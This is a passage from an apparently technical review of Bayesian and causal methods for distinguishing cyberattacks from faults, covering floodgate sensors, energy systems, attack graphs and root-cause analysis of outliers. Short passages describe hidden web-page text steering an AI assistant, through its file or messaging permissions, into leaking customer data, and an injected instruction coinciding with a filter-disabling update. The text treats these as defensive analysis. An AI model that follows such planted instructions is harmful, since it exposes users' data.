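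The floodgate study instead asks about each inhibitor with every other factor in its neutral state. For maintenance, it in effect asks how probable a technical failure is when maintenance is poor and nothing favours an attack. The study uses the answer directly as the inhibitor's strength. But under the DeMorgan rule, the correct answer is 1 − leak × (1 − d), where d is the inhibitor's strength. With a leak of 0.05, this lies between 0.95 and 1 for any value of d, so the answer gives almost no information about d.

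The error could change the diagnosis. If the true strength of poor maintenance were 0.5 instead of 0.75, the probability of attack in the second row of the table would be 0.49 instead of 0.24, and an operator who now expects a technical failure would not know which cause to expect.

An experiment by Maaskant and Druzdzel provides some evidence on the rule but doesn't settle this point. They had 24 students play a fictional game with four inputs and one output. After 160 trials, each student estimated the game's probabilities twice, once by filling in all 16 table entries and once by giving the numbers the DeMorgan rule needs. With one student excluded for probably confusing promoting with inhibiting, the average error was 0.238 with the rule and 0.257 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). The rule saved work without a measurable loss of accuracy, but the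 game itself followed the rule, which favoured it in the comparison. The game's inputs were two causes and two "barriers", which the paper defines as causes that act through their absence, so the game did not test inhibitors, the part of the rule that the floodgate network adds to the noisy-OR.

### Pooling ten experts

Ten experts on the safety or security of Dutch water management supplied the probabilities, five in a workshop and five by questionnaire. *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks to distinguish between intentional attacks* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2023) describes how the DeMorgan rule and a probability scale marked with both numbers and words reduced the experts' workload. Workshop participants answered individually before discussing their reasons. The moderator did not push for agreement, since that could have biased the answers.

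The researchers then took a weighted average of the answers, a method called linear pooling:

P(X) = ∑ᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(X)

Pᵢ(X) is expert i's probability, and the weights wᵢ are equal and add up to one. Four of the ten experts left gaps or gave unusable answers. The researchers kept all ten experts and dropped only the missing answers, so different entries in the network may average the views of different groups of experts.

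Averaging experts' inputs can give a different result from averaging their conclusions. Suppose one expert gives an attack a prior probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, and both think a test result is nine times as likely under an attack as under a failure. After that result, their posteriors are 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.70. Averaging the priors first gives a pooled prior of 0.3 and a posterior of 0.79. The floodgate researchers averaged the inputs because running ten networks during an emergency would take too long and the gaps would have left some of the networks incomplete.

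Either kind of average hides disagreement. An operator who sees 0.79 cannot tell whether the experts agreed or half of them saw no reason to suspect an attack. The researchers published the spread of answers for five variables and found it narrow for most of them. This suggests the experts were fairly consistent, but all ten came from one small professional community and could share the same mistake.

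### Two invented scenarios

The researchers demonstrated the network on two scenarios they had invented. In the first, strangers cannot easily reach the sensor or its cable, maintenance is poor, the site is prone to fouling, the cable has deteriorated, and the sensor works again after cleaning. The network gives a technical failure a higher probability than an attack. In the second, maintenance is good and the site is sheltered, but strangers can easily reach the sensor, and a second sensor also sends wrong measurements. The network then gives an attack the higher probability.

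These are easy cases, because nearly all the evidence in each supports one answer, which most operators would reach without the network. A network is more useful when the evidence conflicts, as it might if an attacker imitated a fault. The researchers had no access to a working floodgate and no suitable test installation in the Netherlands, so they never tried the network on a real incident. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how much an operator should trust it.

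They think the graph could be a starting point for similar installations elsewhere, but that the probabilities apply only to one type of floodgate in one Dutch setting. Anyone building such a network for an AI assistant would have to elicit both the factors and the probabilities from scratch.

### When attack and failure exclude each other

"Attack" and "technical failure" are the two states of one variable, so their probabilities always add up to one. Anything that raises the probability of an attack lowers the probability of a failure by the same amount, and the network cannot represent a sensor that has been attacked and has also failed.

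This loses more when the causes often occur together. In the original assistant example, an injected instruction and a faulty update were both present in only about 1.5 per cent of abnormal outputs, so a single variable with exclusive states would have been a fair approximation. In the variant where the update disables the assistant's filter, both were present in about 23 per cent of abnormal outputs. A floodgate could resemble the variant, for example if a fault in one component disabled a check that would have stopped an attacker. The word "major" in "major cause" doesn't solve the problem, because when a failure needed both causes, neither is the major one and the operator has to deal with both.

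Exclusive states also distort the meaning of the factors. This network treats poor maintenance as an inhibitor of attacks only because it makes a failure more probable, even though it does not stop anyone from attacking a sensor. If attack and failure were separate nodes, both pointing to the wrong measurements, poor maintenance would raise the probability of a failure, and explaining away would then lower the probability of an attack. Experts would not have to estimate how strongly poor maintenance "inhibits" an attack.

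Sometimes the causes are mutually exclusive, as when a pathologist must choose between natural death, suicide, accident and murder. Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2016), in *How to model mutually exclusive events based on independent causal pathways*, show that even then it is awkward to represent the causes as states of a single variable. Each factor is usually relevant to only one hypothesis, but the variable's probability table must have an entry for every combination of hypothesis and factor states. Their example has six hypotheses and seven yes-or-no factors, so the table has 768 entries. Whether the dead person often swam in the sea matters only to the accident hypothesis, yet the analyst has to set probabilities for it with every combination of the other six factors.

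Fenton and colleagues prefer to give each hypothesis its own yes-or-no node and add a constraint that exactly one is true. Adding a common child node that is true when exactly one hypothesis is true, and entering "true" as evidence for it, enforces this constraint but changes the priors. Two exclusive hypotheses with priors of 0.7 and 0.3 end up with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16 before anyone enters any real evidence, because the constraint favours whichever hypothesis was already more probable.

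They solve this by making the constraint less likely to hold for the more probable hypothesis. If hypothesis i has prior xᵢ, the constraint is true with probability 1 − xᵢ when only that hypothesis is true, and with probability zero when several are. For the two hypotheses, the weights become 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, which are again in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3. An extra state can cover the case in which none of the listed hypotheses is true. The method works only if the hypotheses have no common ancestor. This would be a problem for floodgates, where a careless maintenance department could cause both worn cables and outdated firmware.

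### Three causes in an energy system

Ahsan, Zhu and Liu used separate nodes without any constraint in *Bayesian Network-based Reasoning for Assisting the Differentiation between Cyberattacks and Undetected Faults*. They studied distributed energy systems, in which software collects measurements from many small sources, such as solar arrays, and sends commands back. Some physical faults escape the usual fault detectors. An anomaly detector may still raise an alert, but the alert looks the same as one caused by an attack.

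The network automates a method from the same group's *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026). The method, based on a graph of how data move through the control software, compares field measurements, network traffic and the program's log against a list of suspicious patterns. A human analyst then had to weigh the matches, which was slow and prone to error.

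Each pattern has a node in the Bayesian network that records whether it appeared. The pattern nodes feed into nodes for deviations in the field, in the network and in the program. Two further nodes summarise the overall deviation and are the parents of three yes-or-no causes: a system fault, false data injection (an attacker forges measurements) and memory corruption (an attacker alters values inside the running program). Ahsan and colleagues say the probabilities come from expert elicitation but do not describe the experts. Many of the probabilities follow a simple scheme, such as 0.9 for a deviation when its pattern is present and 0.2 when it is absent.

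They ran the network on four incidents whose causes they knew:

| Case | True cause | System fault | False data injection | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System fault | 78% | 55% | 31% |
| 2 | False data injection | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| 3 | Memory corruption | 19% | 29% | 75% |
| 4 | Memory corruption | 50% | 24% | 69% |

The true cause ranks first in every case. Case 4 is the most impressive because the system-wide pattern suggested a fault, and only the deviations inside the program indicated memory corruption.

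The posteriors in case 1 add up to 164 per cent because, as in the assistant example, the causes have separate nodes and can be present together. An operator would be wrong to read them as shares of a single total. Taken literally, a 55 per cent probability of false data injection is a good reason to investigate an attack, even though a fault ranks first.

Four correct answers are weak evidence, however, because Ahsan and colleagues designed the network's structure partly from what they learned in the same four cases. They also built a separate network for each case from its pattern matches, and the nodes for unexpected deviations in outgoing commands appear only in the networks for the two memory-corruption cases. A fair test would fix one network in advance and run it on new incidents.

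### Arrows from symptoms to causes

In the floodgate network, the arrows run from the cause to the tests, which is the direction Fenton and colleagues also expect for diagnostic evidence. In the energy network, they run the other way, from the observed patterns through the deviations to the causes. Bayes' rule permits this, but to represent the same probabilities, a reversed network usually needs extra arrows between causes that share a symptom, and the energy network has none.

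The energy network has no separate entry for the prior probability of an attack, because its only nodes without parents are symptoms. If attacks became ten times as common, an analyst would have to revise all the attack nodes' tables, rather than the one number that would change in a network with arrows from cause to effect, because every entry in those tables depends on the old frequency.

Explaining away is also lost, at least in its usual form, because the three causes have no common effect in the graph, not even the alert that started the investigation. If the two summary nodes were known exactly, confirming a system fault would not change the probability of an attack. When they are uncertain, a confirmed fault can still change that probability, but only by changing the estimate of how large the deviations were, not by accounting for the alert.

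The network also cannot predict what an intervention would do. Because the causes have no children, setting "memory corruption" to "no" from outside would leave the probability of every symptom unchanged, as though removing the attack could not remove its traces. The network can therefore support a claim that an attack was present, but not that the attack was necessary for the failure or made failures more frequent.

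The arrows between pattern nodes encode how one program variable depends on another. The probabilities on these arrows affect the diagnosis only when some pattern results are missing or uncertain. When an analyst enters every result as certain, the probabilities cancel out, which limits the value of what Ahsan and colleagues present as a special source of domain knowledge.

### How far a small change can move the answer

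Experts cannot tell 0.7 from 0.8 with much confidence, so a diagnosis should not change with such small differences. The effect of an error depends on which number is wrong. One floodgate sensor has a 0.24 prior probability of attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a second sensor also gives wrong readings with probability 0.6 under an attack and 0.05 under a technical failure. If it does give wrong readings, the posterior probability of attack is 0.79. Raising the 0.6 to 0.65 makes it 0.80. Raising the 0.05 by the same amount, to 0.10, lowers it to 0.65, and at 0.20 it falls to 0.49. The second sensor's readings affect the result through the ratio between these two probabilities, so small probabilities need the most care, and they are also the hardest to estimate. Outsiders cannot run this check on the floodgate network while its numbers remain secret.

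Ahsan and colleagues tested their own network by first changing entries in a few tables. They then replaced definite observations ("found" or "not found") with soft evidence, where the analyst enters a probability for the observation.

| Test | System fault | False data injection | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 as first run | 78% | 55% | 31% |
| Case 1, three tables changed | 51% | 51% | 35% |
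| Case 1, one observation uncertain | 52% | 55% | 31% |
| Case 2 as first run | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| Case 2, two tables changed | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Case 2, two observations uncertain | 52% | 61% | 28% |

In case 1, the true cause was a system fault. Lowering a few entries, mostly from 0.9 to 0.7 or 0.8, turned a lead of 23 percentage points into a tie. Many experts would find both sets of numbers reasonable, so the original ranking depended a good deal on the values chosen.

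Making a single observation uncertain did more damage. When the analyst gave even odds that the pattern in the field measurements was present, the posterior for a fault, the true cause, fell 26 points, below that for false data injection. Without explaining away, the posteriors for the two rival causes did not rise, even though something must still have caused the alert.

Ahsan and colleagues also describe the changed tables in case 2 as a drastic failure. That seems too harsh, because false data injection, the true cause, still ranks first at 52 per cent, against 37 for the next cause. Its lead shrank from 43 points to 15, which matters to an operator who acts only on a clear lead. But an operator who investigates the most probable cause first would still have started with the true one. The true cause also stayed first when two observations became uncertain.

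Tests on physical equipment would show whether such errors matter in practice. Müller et al. (2024) discuss CyPhERS, a system that reasons about events in both the network and the physical process. Its developers had tried it on a laboratory water-distribution plant that ran through simple, repeating patterns, and the system needed human operators to take part. Müller et al. expect distributed energy sources to be harder, because their output varies with the weather and consumer behaviour, so a departure from the usual pattern is weaker evidence that anything is wrong.

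## Tracing an intruder's steps with Bayesian attack graphs

The floodgate and energy networks help an operator decide whether an attack occurred. Once the operator knows that one did, they still have to find out which machines the intruder came through and which others the intruder may control. An attack graph shows the steps by which an intruder could combine weaknesses to reach a target. When each step has a probability, the graph becomes a Bayesian network.

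*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces such diagrams back to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991. Weiss's trees closely resemble the fault trees used in safety engineering. By 2012 there were more than 30 related methods.

### Privileges and the steps between them

Some attack graphs have one node for every possible state of the network. They quickly become unmanageable, partly because the same attack appears once for every order in which an intruder could carry out its steps. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, use the more compact logical attack graph. Its nodes are conditions, such as "the intruder can run programs on the web server", and exploits, which are ways of using a weakness. Arrows run from the conditions an exploit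 requires to the exploit, and from the exploit to the privilege it gives. The graph does not represent each order of steps separately, because the model assumes that an intruder keeps every privilege gained.

Analysts usually generate these graphs with software such as MulVAL, which builds them from network scans. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace et al., 2020) describes MulVAL's output. Nodes without parents represent facts about the network, such as a known flaw or a permitted connection. AND nodes represent actions, which are possible only when all their parent conditions are met. For example, to attack a database, an intruder needs both a flaw in it and a machine that can connect to it. OR nodes represent privileges, which an intruder can gain through any one parent.

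In the Bayesian version of Muñoz-González and colleagues, each arrow into a node has a probability pᵢ that the intruder succeeds in using it. The conditional probability tables follow from two rules:

AND: P(node | all parents reached) = ∏ pᵢ, and 0 if any parent is missing

OR: P(node | parents reached) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ) over the parents reached, and 0 if there are none

The OR rule is a noisy-OR without a leak. The basic model leaves out undiscovered flaws, employees who abuse their access, and intruders who trick someone into letting them in. An analyst can add a node for each, but has little basis for choosing its probability.

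### Severity scores as probabilities

Most of the probabilities come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, acknowledge that the scores estimate a flaw's impact, not how often intruders succeed in exploiting it. They prefer the score's exploitability component, which is at least meant to measure difficulty. They divide it by ten to get a probability, and lower any 1.0 to 0.95 because even an easy exploit can fail. Other researchers divide the whole score by ten, so they treat a more damaging flaw as easier to exploit.

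Matthews and colleagues use only the attack complexity rating, and assign a probability of 0.71 to low complexity and 0.35 to high. The choice of conversion matters because errors multiply along a path. An intruder who has to exploit three of the easiest flaws in a row has a 0.86 chance of success if each flaw is assigned 0.95, but only a 0.36 chance if each is assigned 0.71.

Neither conversion accounts for the intruder's skill and tools. Muñoz-González and colleagues reply that administrators use the probabilities to rank threats, so the exact values matter less than large differences between them. This is a fair defence when deciding what to patch first, but a weaker one after a break-in, when an investigator may have to decide whether a probability is high enough to justify shutting down a machine.

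### A break-in at the database

Suppose an intruder gains control of a company's web server with probability 0.6 and of a workstation with probability 0.3, independently. The intruder can break into the database from the server with probability 0.5 and from the workstation with probability 0.4.

| Machines the intruder controls | Prior probability | Chance of a database break-in | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
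| Neither | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Server only | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| Workstation only | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.048 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.126 |

The products add up to 0.384, the probability that the intruder reaches the database. Attack-graph researchers call this kind of prediction static analysis. Administrators use it before an incident to decide which weaknesses to fix.

Updating the probabilities after evidence of a break-in is called dynamic analysis. Once investigators know that the intruder reached the database, the server's probability rises from 0.6 to (0.210 + 0.126) / 0.384 = 0.875, and the workstation's from 0.3 to about 0.45. If they then find that the intruder never controlled the server, only the workstation row is left, and the workstation's probability becomes 1.

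That certainty comes from the zero in the first row, which rules out any unknown route to the database. With a leak of 0.05, the workstation's probability would be 0.79. If investigators also cleared the workstation, the network without a leak would give no answer, because it assigns zero probability to their findings.

The 0.875 is only the probability that the intruder was on the server. The probability that the server was necessary for the break-in is lower, at 0.69, because the route from the server may have failed or the route from the workstation may also have worked.

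### Which numbers matter most

Since the probabilities are rough, it helps to know which of them affect the answer. Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel (2021), in *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, measure this by setting one fact about the network to true and then to false, and taking the difference in the probability that the intruder reaches the target. In their example network, which has a web server, workstations and a database, the difference is 0.78 for the flaw in the database software and 0.44 for a user's visit to a malicious website, but only 0.02 for the web server's permission to connect to the database. An analyst with limited time should therefore check the first two.

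This measure applies to prediction, and different numbers can matter in a diagnosis. In the database example, halving the server's prior to 0.3 lowers the predicted probability of a break-in from 0.384 to 0.25. After a break-in, the server is still the more likely of the two machines, but the gap narrows from 0.875 against 0.45 to 0.67 against 0.58. Investigators would then have good reason to examine both machines at once.

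### Alarms, patches and the intruder's starting point

Muñoz-González and colleagues (2016) analyse a small company network with a mail server, a web server and a database. Before any evidence, the probability that the intruder reaches the database is 0.799. An alarm on the mail server raises this to 0.848. If the administrator then patches the flaw that leads from the mail server to the database, it falls to 0.242.

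The patch is an intervention, so setting that arrow's probability to zero represents it correctly. But the graph does not represent when events happen, so the figure of 0.242 holds only if the intruder had not used the flaw before it was patched. An administrator who patches after an alarm usually cannot be sure of that.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also treat the alarm as infallible in this example. They acknowledge that false alarms are usually very common, but assume analysts have already filtered them out. Their alternative adds the alarm's error rate to the tables for the intruder's privileges, which makes it harder to distinguish a machine the intruder controls from one that only triggers an alarm. A cleaner method, which they credit to Xie and colleagues, gives the alarm its own node with an arrow from the machine's true state.

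Suppose the evidence of the database break-in is an alarm that sounds in 90 per cent of break-ins and 5 per cent of other cases. After the alarm, the probability that the server was compromised is 0.84, slightly below the 0.875 for a confirmed break-in. The difference is much larger once investigators have cleared the server. The probability that the workstation was compromised then rises only to 0.77, and the probability of a database break-in falls from 0.92 to 0.71. Clearing the most likely route makes a false alarm more likely, and a network that treats alarms as certain cannot account for this.

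Researchers also disagree about the prior probability of the node where every path begins. Some let the administrator set it to reflect how likely or how capable an attacker is. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2015) fix it at 1 because an intruder always has full control of his own machine. They object that with a prior of 0.7, evidence on one path also raises the probabilities on unrelated paths, which could mislead an investigator about the intruder's route.

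The rise is correct, however, because the evidence shows that there is an intruder, who may have tried the other paths as well. The posteriors are the same with either prior, but fixing the node at 1 changes what a prediction means. The 0.799 for the database is the probability of a break-in given that someone is already attacking, not a forecast of how often break-ins will happen.

### Exact answers from a junction tree

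The database example has eight joint states, but a graph with 40 yes-or-no nodes has about a trillion, and a table of their probabilities would take up 8,192 gigabytes. Exact methods avoid building that table by working on a few variables at a time.

Variable elimination removes the variables one by one, each time multiplying only the tables that contain the variable and then summing over its values. The analyst has to rerun it for each node whose probability they want. The junction tree algorithm groups the variables only once, into overlapping clusters arranged in a tree, and passes summaries of the shared variables along the branches in both directions. The analyst can then read the probabilities of all nodes off the clusters. The amount of computation depends on the largest cluster, whose table doubles in size with each extra variable.

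Muñoz-González and colleagues timed the junction tree method and variable elimination on random graphs in 2015. With 130 nodes and at most two parents per node, the junction tree took less than a second and variable elimination took almost 1,000 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours the junction tree, which used a good order for removing variables, while variable elimination used a random one. The largest table in variable elimination covered about 23 variables and needed 64 megabytes, while the largest in the junction tree covered 14 variables and needed an eighth of a megabyte.

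The junction tree also becomes impractical on denser graphs. In the 2016 experiments, a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could handle only 80 nodes when each had up to four parents. Company networks usually consist of subnetworks with few links between them, which keeps the tree's clusters small. On graphs with that structure, most of the computation goes into building the tree, which a company can do before any incident. Updating the tree with new evidence took less than a second in the 2015 tests.

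### Approximate answers for larger graphs

Loopy belief propagation passes the same kind of summaries along the original graph instead of between clusters, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing. The result is exact on a tree. But when two paths leave one machine and meet again at another, the method treats them as independent and can count the same information twice. In the small company network, this gives the database a probability of 0.805 instead of the exact 0.799.

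The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2016) analysed graphs of 3,000 nodes in about 60 seconds on an ordinary laptop. The average error was at most 0.032 on random graphs of 40 nodes and 0.038 on clustered graphs of 100 nodes, and it was smaller when the share of AND nodes was higher. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the severity scores. But they were measured on graphs far smaller than 3,000 nodes and on predictions made without evidence, so they are a poor guide to how accurately the method traces an intruder through a large network. No theorem guarantees that the calculation converges, although it did in all their tests.

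Matthews and colleagues (2021) prefer simulation, which gets closer to the correct answer as the number of simulated attacks grows. The simplest version generates random attacks and discards those that contradict the evidence. It discards most of them when the evidence is improbable, and it ran out of time with more than three pieces of evidence on a 200-node graph.

Likelihood weighting keeps every simulated attack. For the database break-in, the program would give the intruder control of the server in 60 per cent of attacks and of the workstation in 30 per cent. It would set the database to "broken into" in all of them, then weight each attack by the probability of a break-in given which of the two machines the intruder controls, which is 0, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.7. The posterior probability that the intruder controlled the server is the total weight of the attacks in which the server is compromised,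 divided by the total weight of all attacks.

Matthews and colleagues compared likelihood weighting with a third technique, which simulates backward from the evidence. They ran both until the error for each node was 0.02 on graphs of up to 1,500 nodes, and 0.04 on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Backward simulation did best with a single piece of evidence on the smaller graphs. Likelihood weighting was faster on the largest graphs regardless of the amount of evidence, and they recommend it for most purposes.

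In the graphs that Matthews and colleagues build, only the nodes without parents are random, and their values determine every other node. Evidence on any of those other nodes therefore has a weight of either 0 or 1, so likelihood weighting discards simulated attacks that contradict the evidence, just as the simplest method does. An alert that an intruder has reached a machine is evidence of this kind, so the measured advantage of likelihood weighting may not extend to tracing an intruder from such an alert.

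### Why real attack graphs contain cycles

A Bayesian network cannot contain a cycle, but the graphs that MulVAL builds from network scans routinely do. In an example from Matthews and colleagues (2020), an intruder on a workstation can attack the web server, and an intruder on the server can tamper with the company's website and infect the workstations of people who visit it. The graph has a cycle because each machine is a possible way into the other.

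Suppose that, in the database example, an intruder on the server can infect the workstation with probability 0.5, and one on the workstation can take over the server with probability 0.2. Repeatedly updating each machine's probability from the other's until both settle gives 0.642 for the server and 0.525 for the workstation, whereas the correct values are 0.624 and 0.510. The estimates are too high because this method treats an intruder's return from the workstation to the server as a new route to the server.

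The usual remedy is to delete an arrow. This is harmless if the arrow belongs to a step that requires its own result, because nobody can take that step. It is also harmless to delete the arrow leading back to a cycle's only entrance, because an attacker must already have reached the entrance to use it. But this cycle has two entrances, so deleting either arrow removes a real route. Without the arrow from the server, the workstation's probability would be 0.3. Even a harmless deletion can become a mistake later if a newly discovered flaw opens a second entrance.

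Another remedy is to unfold the graph by making a separate copy of each node for every path that leads to it. This keeps all the routes, but the number of copies grows very quickly. Matthews and colleagues cite one such method that remained efficient only for networks of up to 70 hosts (machines).

Their own algorithm leaves the graph unchanged. For each node, it follows the paths backward and stops any node on a cycle from contributing to its own probability. It took about 155 minutes in the worst case, a graph of 15,000 nodes in which every node that has parents is on a cycle. Its average error was 0.011 on graphs without cycles and with at most 26 nodes, where exact answers were available.

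However, the algorithm computes the probability of only one node at a time. To find the probability that the intruder controlled the server, given the database break-in, an investigator needs the probability that both happened. The algorithm can therefore predict an attack on a graph with cycles but cannot trace the intruder's steps afterwards.

Simulation can avoid this problem. Matthews and colleagues prove that if an analyst fixes the nodes without parents, starts with every other node off and applies the AND and OR rules repeatedly, nodes never switch back off, so the process must end. An analyst could simulate many random attacks this way and keep those that agree with the evidence. This would give posteriors on a graph with cycles, but slowly if the evidence is improbable.

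### From test graphs to real networks

Most of these measurements come from artificial graphs. In 2016, Muñoz-González and colleagues knew of no public collection of attack graphs from real systems. Matthews and colleagues (2020) scanned three test networks of 10, 15 and 15 hosts, built to resemble those of real companies. The scans produced graphs of 1,053, 2,234 and 2,341 nodes, all with cycles, and the algorithm took between 3 and 12 seconds.

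Those sizes cast doubt on the same paper's claim that 15,000 nodes correspond to at least 750 hosts with five flaws each. That would be 20 nodes per host, but the scanned networks had 105 to 156. At the scanned networks' rate, 15,000 nodes would cover only about 100 to 140 hosts, unless the analyst merged similar machines into one node.

The experiments in these four papers measure speed and agreement with exact calculation. They do not compare the most probable path with an intruder's recorded path, so they cannot show whether the graphs lead investigators to the right machine. Even an exact calculation can be wrong about the intruder if the graph's probabilities are wrong or a route is missing.

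Bayesian attack graphs may suit industrial networks better than office networks. In *Inferring Adversarial Behavior in Cyber-physical Power Systems*, Sahu and Davis argue that the control networks of power grids change less, so engineers know more about them in advance. They build attack graphs for five modelled grids with 8 to 300 substations. Each graph shows how an intruder could move through computers towards physical equipment such as circuit breakers.

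An attack graph for an AI assistant could start from hidden text on a web page and lead, through the assistant's permission to open files or send messages, to a leak of customer data. The usual model assumes that an intruder never loses a privilege, but an injected instruction may vanish when the session ends. The model also treats success against one machine as irrelevant to success against another, but hidden text that works on one copy of an assistant will probably work on every other copy. The company would not have to rely on severity scores, because it could test the hidden text many times on a separate copy and measure how often the assistant follows it.

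## Finding where an anomaly that has spread began

An attack graph can trace an intruder only along steps that somebody listed in advance. Operators of a cloud service or a water plant often have no such list. When a disturbance spreads through the system, many of their hundreds of measurements become abnormal at once. The operators need to find the root cause, which is the variable whose own mechanism stopped behaving normally, and separate it from the variables that only reacted to abnormal inputs.

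An anomaly can begin in a variable other than the one with the most extreme measurement. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) shows why with a two-variable example.

### The most extreme value can be a symptom

Suppose that a web page has to wait for a database. Let X be the database's delay and Y the page's total delay, both measured as departures from their averages. The page adds a delay N of its own, so

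Y = X + N

In normal operation, X and N are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). One day X is 2 and N is 1, so Y is 3. The standard deviation of Y is √2, so the page is 2.1 standard deviations above its average, while the database is 2 above its own. The page is the stronger outlier, but its own delay, N, was not unusual, since it is 1 or more about 16 per cent of the time. Most of the total delay came from the database.

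### Scoring a value against its causes

Janzing and colleagues measure how extreme a value is with an outlier score:

S(x) = −log P(f(X) ≥ f(x))

The function f determines which values count as extreme: only high values if f(x) = x, or both high and low values if f(x) is the distance of x from the mean. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme as the observed one. With f(x) = x and natural logarithms, the database scores −ln 0.023, or about 3.8, and the page scores −ln 0.017, or about 4.1.

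For any continuous variable, an outlier score of c or more has probability e⁻ᶜ, whatever the variable's units or distribution. The number of standard deviations from the mean doesn't have this property. For example, if X is standard normal and Y is the cube of X, an X of 3 is 3 standard deviations from its mean but puts Y about 7 standard deviations from its own, even though the anomaly came entirely from X. The outlier score is 6.6 for both.

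The conditional outlier score uses the distribution of a variable given the observed values of its parents:

S(y | parents) = −log P(f(Y) ≥ f(y) | parents' values)

Given a database delay of 2, the page reaches 3 only if N is at least 1, which has probability 0.16, so the page's conditional score is about 1.8. The database has no parents, so its score stays at 3.8, and it now clearly ranks first as the suspected origin.

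The analyst must condition on causes, never on effects. Suppose someone drew the arrow backwards, from page to database. A database delay of 2 is quite ordinary on a day when the page is delayed by 3, so the database's conditional score would fall to 1.4. The page, now without parents, would keep its score of 4.1 and look like the root cause. As with the assistant's alarm log, the analyst cannot determine the arrow's direction from the data alone.

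Conditional scores can also measure how unusual the whole event was. Simply adding them would make any large system look abnormal, because each variable scores 1 on average even on a normal day, so for two variables Janzing and colleagues subtract log(1 + sum) from the sum. Here the sum is 5.6 and the corrected score is 3.7, so the day as a whole was about as unusual as the database's delay alone.

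### Dividing the anomaly among its sources

An operator who cares mainly about the page will want to know how much each upstream variable contributed to its delay. Janzing and colleagues divide the page's score using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among the players who produced it. The players are the noise terms of a structural causal model, in which the page's delay is a function of all the noise upstream of it. The database's noise is X.

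Before the analyst knows anything about the day, a page delay of 3 or more has a score of 4.08. The analyst then fixes the noise terms one at a time at the values they had that day. Once all are fixed, the delay is certain and the score is zero. Each term's contribution is the drop that occurs when it is fixed. The size of that drop depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders:

| Order | Drop from fixing X | Drop from fixing N |
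|---|---|---|
| X first | 2.24 | 1.84 |
| N first | 3.78 | 0.29 |
| Average | 3.01 | 1.07 |

The database gets about 3.0 of the page's score and the page itself about 1.1. For any number of noise terms, the formula is

contribution of j = average over orders of [log P(E | T and j fixed) − log P(E | T fixed)]

where E is the event that the target is at least as extreme as observed, and T is the set of terms fixed before j. The contributions always add up to the target's score, and some can be negative. If the database had been delayed by 4 and the page had made up 1, the total would again have been 3. The database would then get 7.1 and the page −3.1, because the page made the delay less extreme than it would otherwise have been.

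### What is counterfactual about the division

Each step in the calculation gives the probability that this particular day would have had a delay this long if some noise terms had been redrawn from their normal distributions while the others kept their actual values. Like the counterfactuals about the assistant, this requires a structural causal model.

The Shapley division doesn't measure whether the anomaly would have happened but for one source's delay. If the database's delay had been drawn again and the page's own delay had stayed at 1, the total would have been below 3 with probability 0.98. If the page's own delay had been drawn again and the database's had stayed at 2, the probability would have been 0.84. The two sources are almost equal by this but-for test, whereas the Shapley division gives the database nearly three times the page's share. This is partly because the test treats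 a total delay of 2.9 as normal. An engineer who only has to get the total below 3 could work on either source, but one who wants to know what went wrong should start with the database.

### What the method assumes about the graph

The method assumes that the analyst has the correct causal graph, that the graph has no cycles, and that it still holds during the anomaly. The analyst also needs an equation for each variable, usually fitted to data from normal operation. The noise terms must be independent, so no hidden factor may disturb two variables at once.

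Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that an anomaly can break these assumptions. They suggest reading a high conditional score as evidence against the hypothesis that the variable still follows its usual model. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a rare natural fluctuation from a fault, a badly fitted equation, or an attacker who has replaced the mechanism.

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024), which Janzing co-wrote, criticises the approach because it needs the graph and the equations, relies on Shapley values, and uses regression models where they have little data. The last problem is hard to avoid, because an equation learned on normal days has to predict what the page does when the database is extremely slow, and such days are rare by definition.

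### Simulated graphs and English rivers

The 2019 experiments tested conditional scores rather than the Shapley division. Janzing and colleagues generated random graphs of 18 variables, most of them with nonlinear relationships. Each variable had a 15 per cent chance of being a root cause, and they shifted the noise of each root cause by a chosen number of standard deviations. They then flagged every variable whose score exceeded a threshold.

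On one graph, conditional scores found the shifted variables much more reliably than ordinary scores once the shift reached two standard deviations. They were also consistently better across 190 graphs. This is expected because a conditional score measures the shift in a variable's noise. The experiment mainly shows that fairly simple regressions are accurate enough for conditional scores to work.

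The real example came from three rivers in Lancashire that join above a measuring station. On 16 March 2019, the flow at that station was 9.58 standard deviations from its average. It was only 2.39 standard deviations from the model's prediction given the upstream flows, so most of the anomaly had come from upstream. Three days earlier, the conditional scores had been very high at that station and the three upstream. Janzing and colleagues suggest heavy rain that morning as an explanation. The graph had no variable for rain, so the method flagged four separate anomalies that probably had one cause.

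*Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) is a later version of the work that centres the method on each variable's contribution to the target's score. The evaluation again uses simulations and extreme river flows, and the method still requires the graph and the equations. Most later papers try to improve on this version.

### When the fault is in a link

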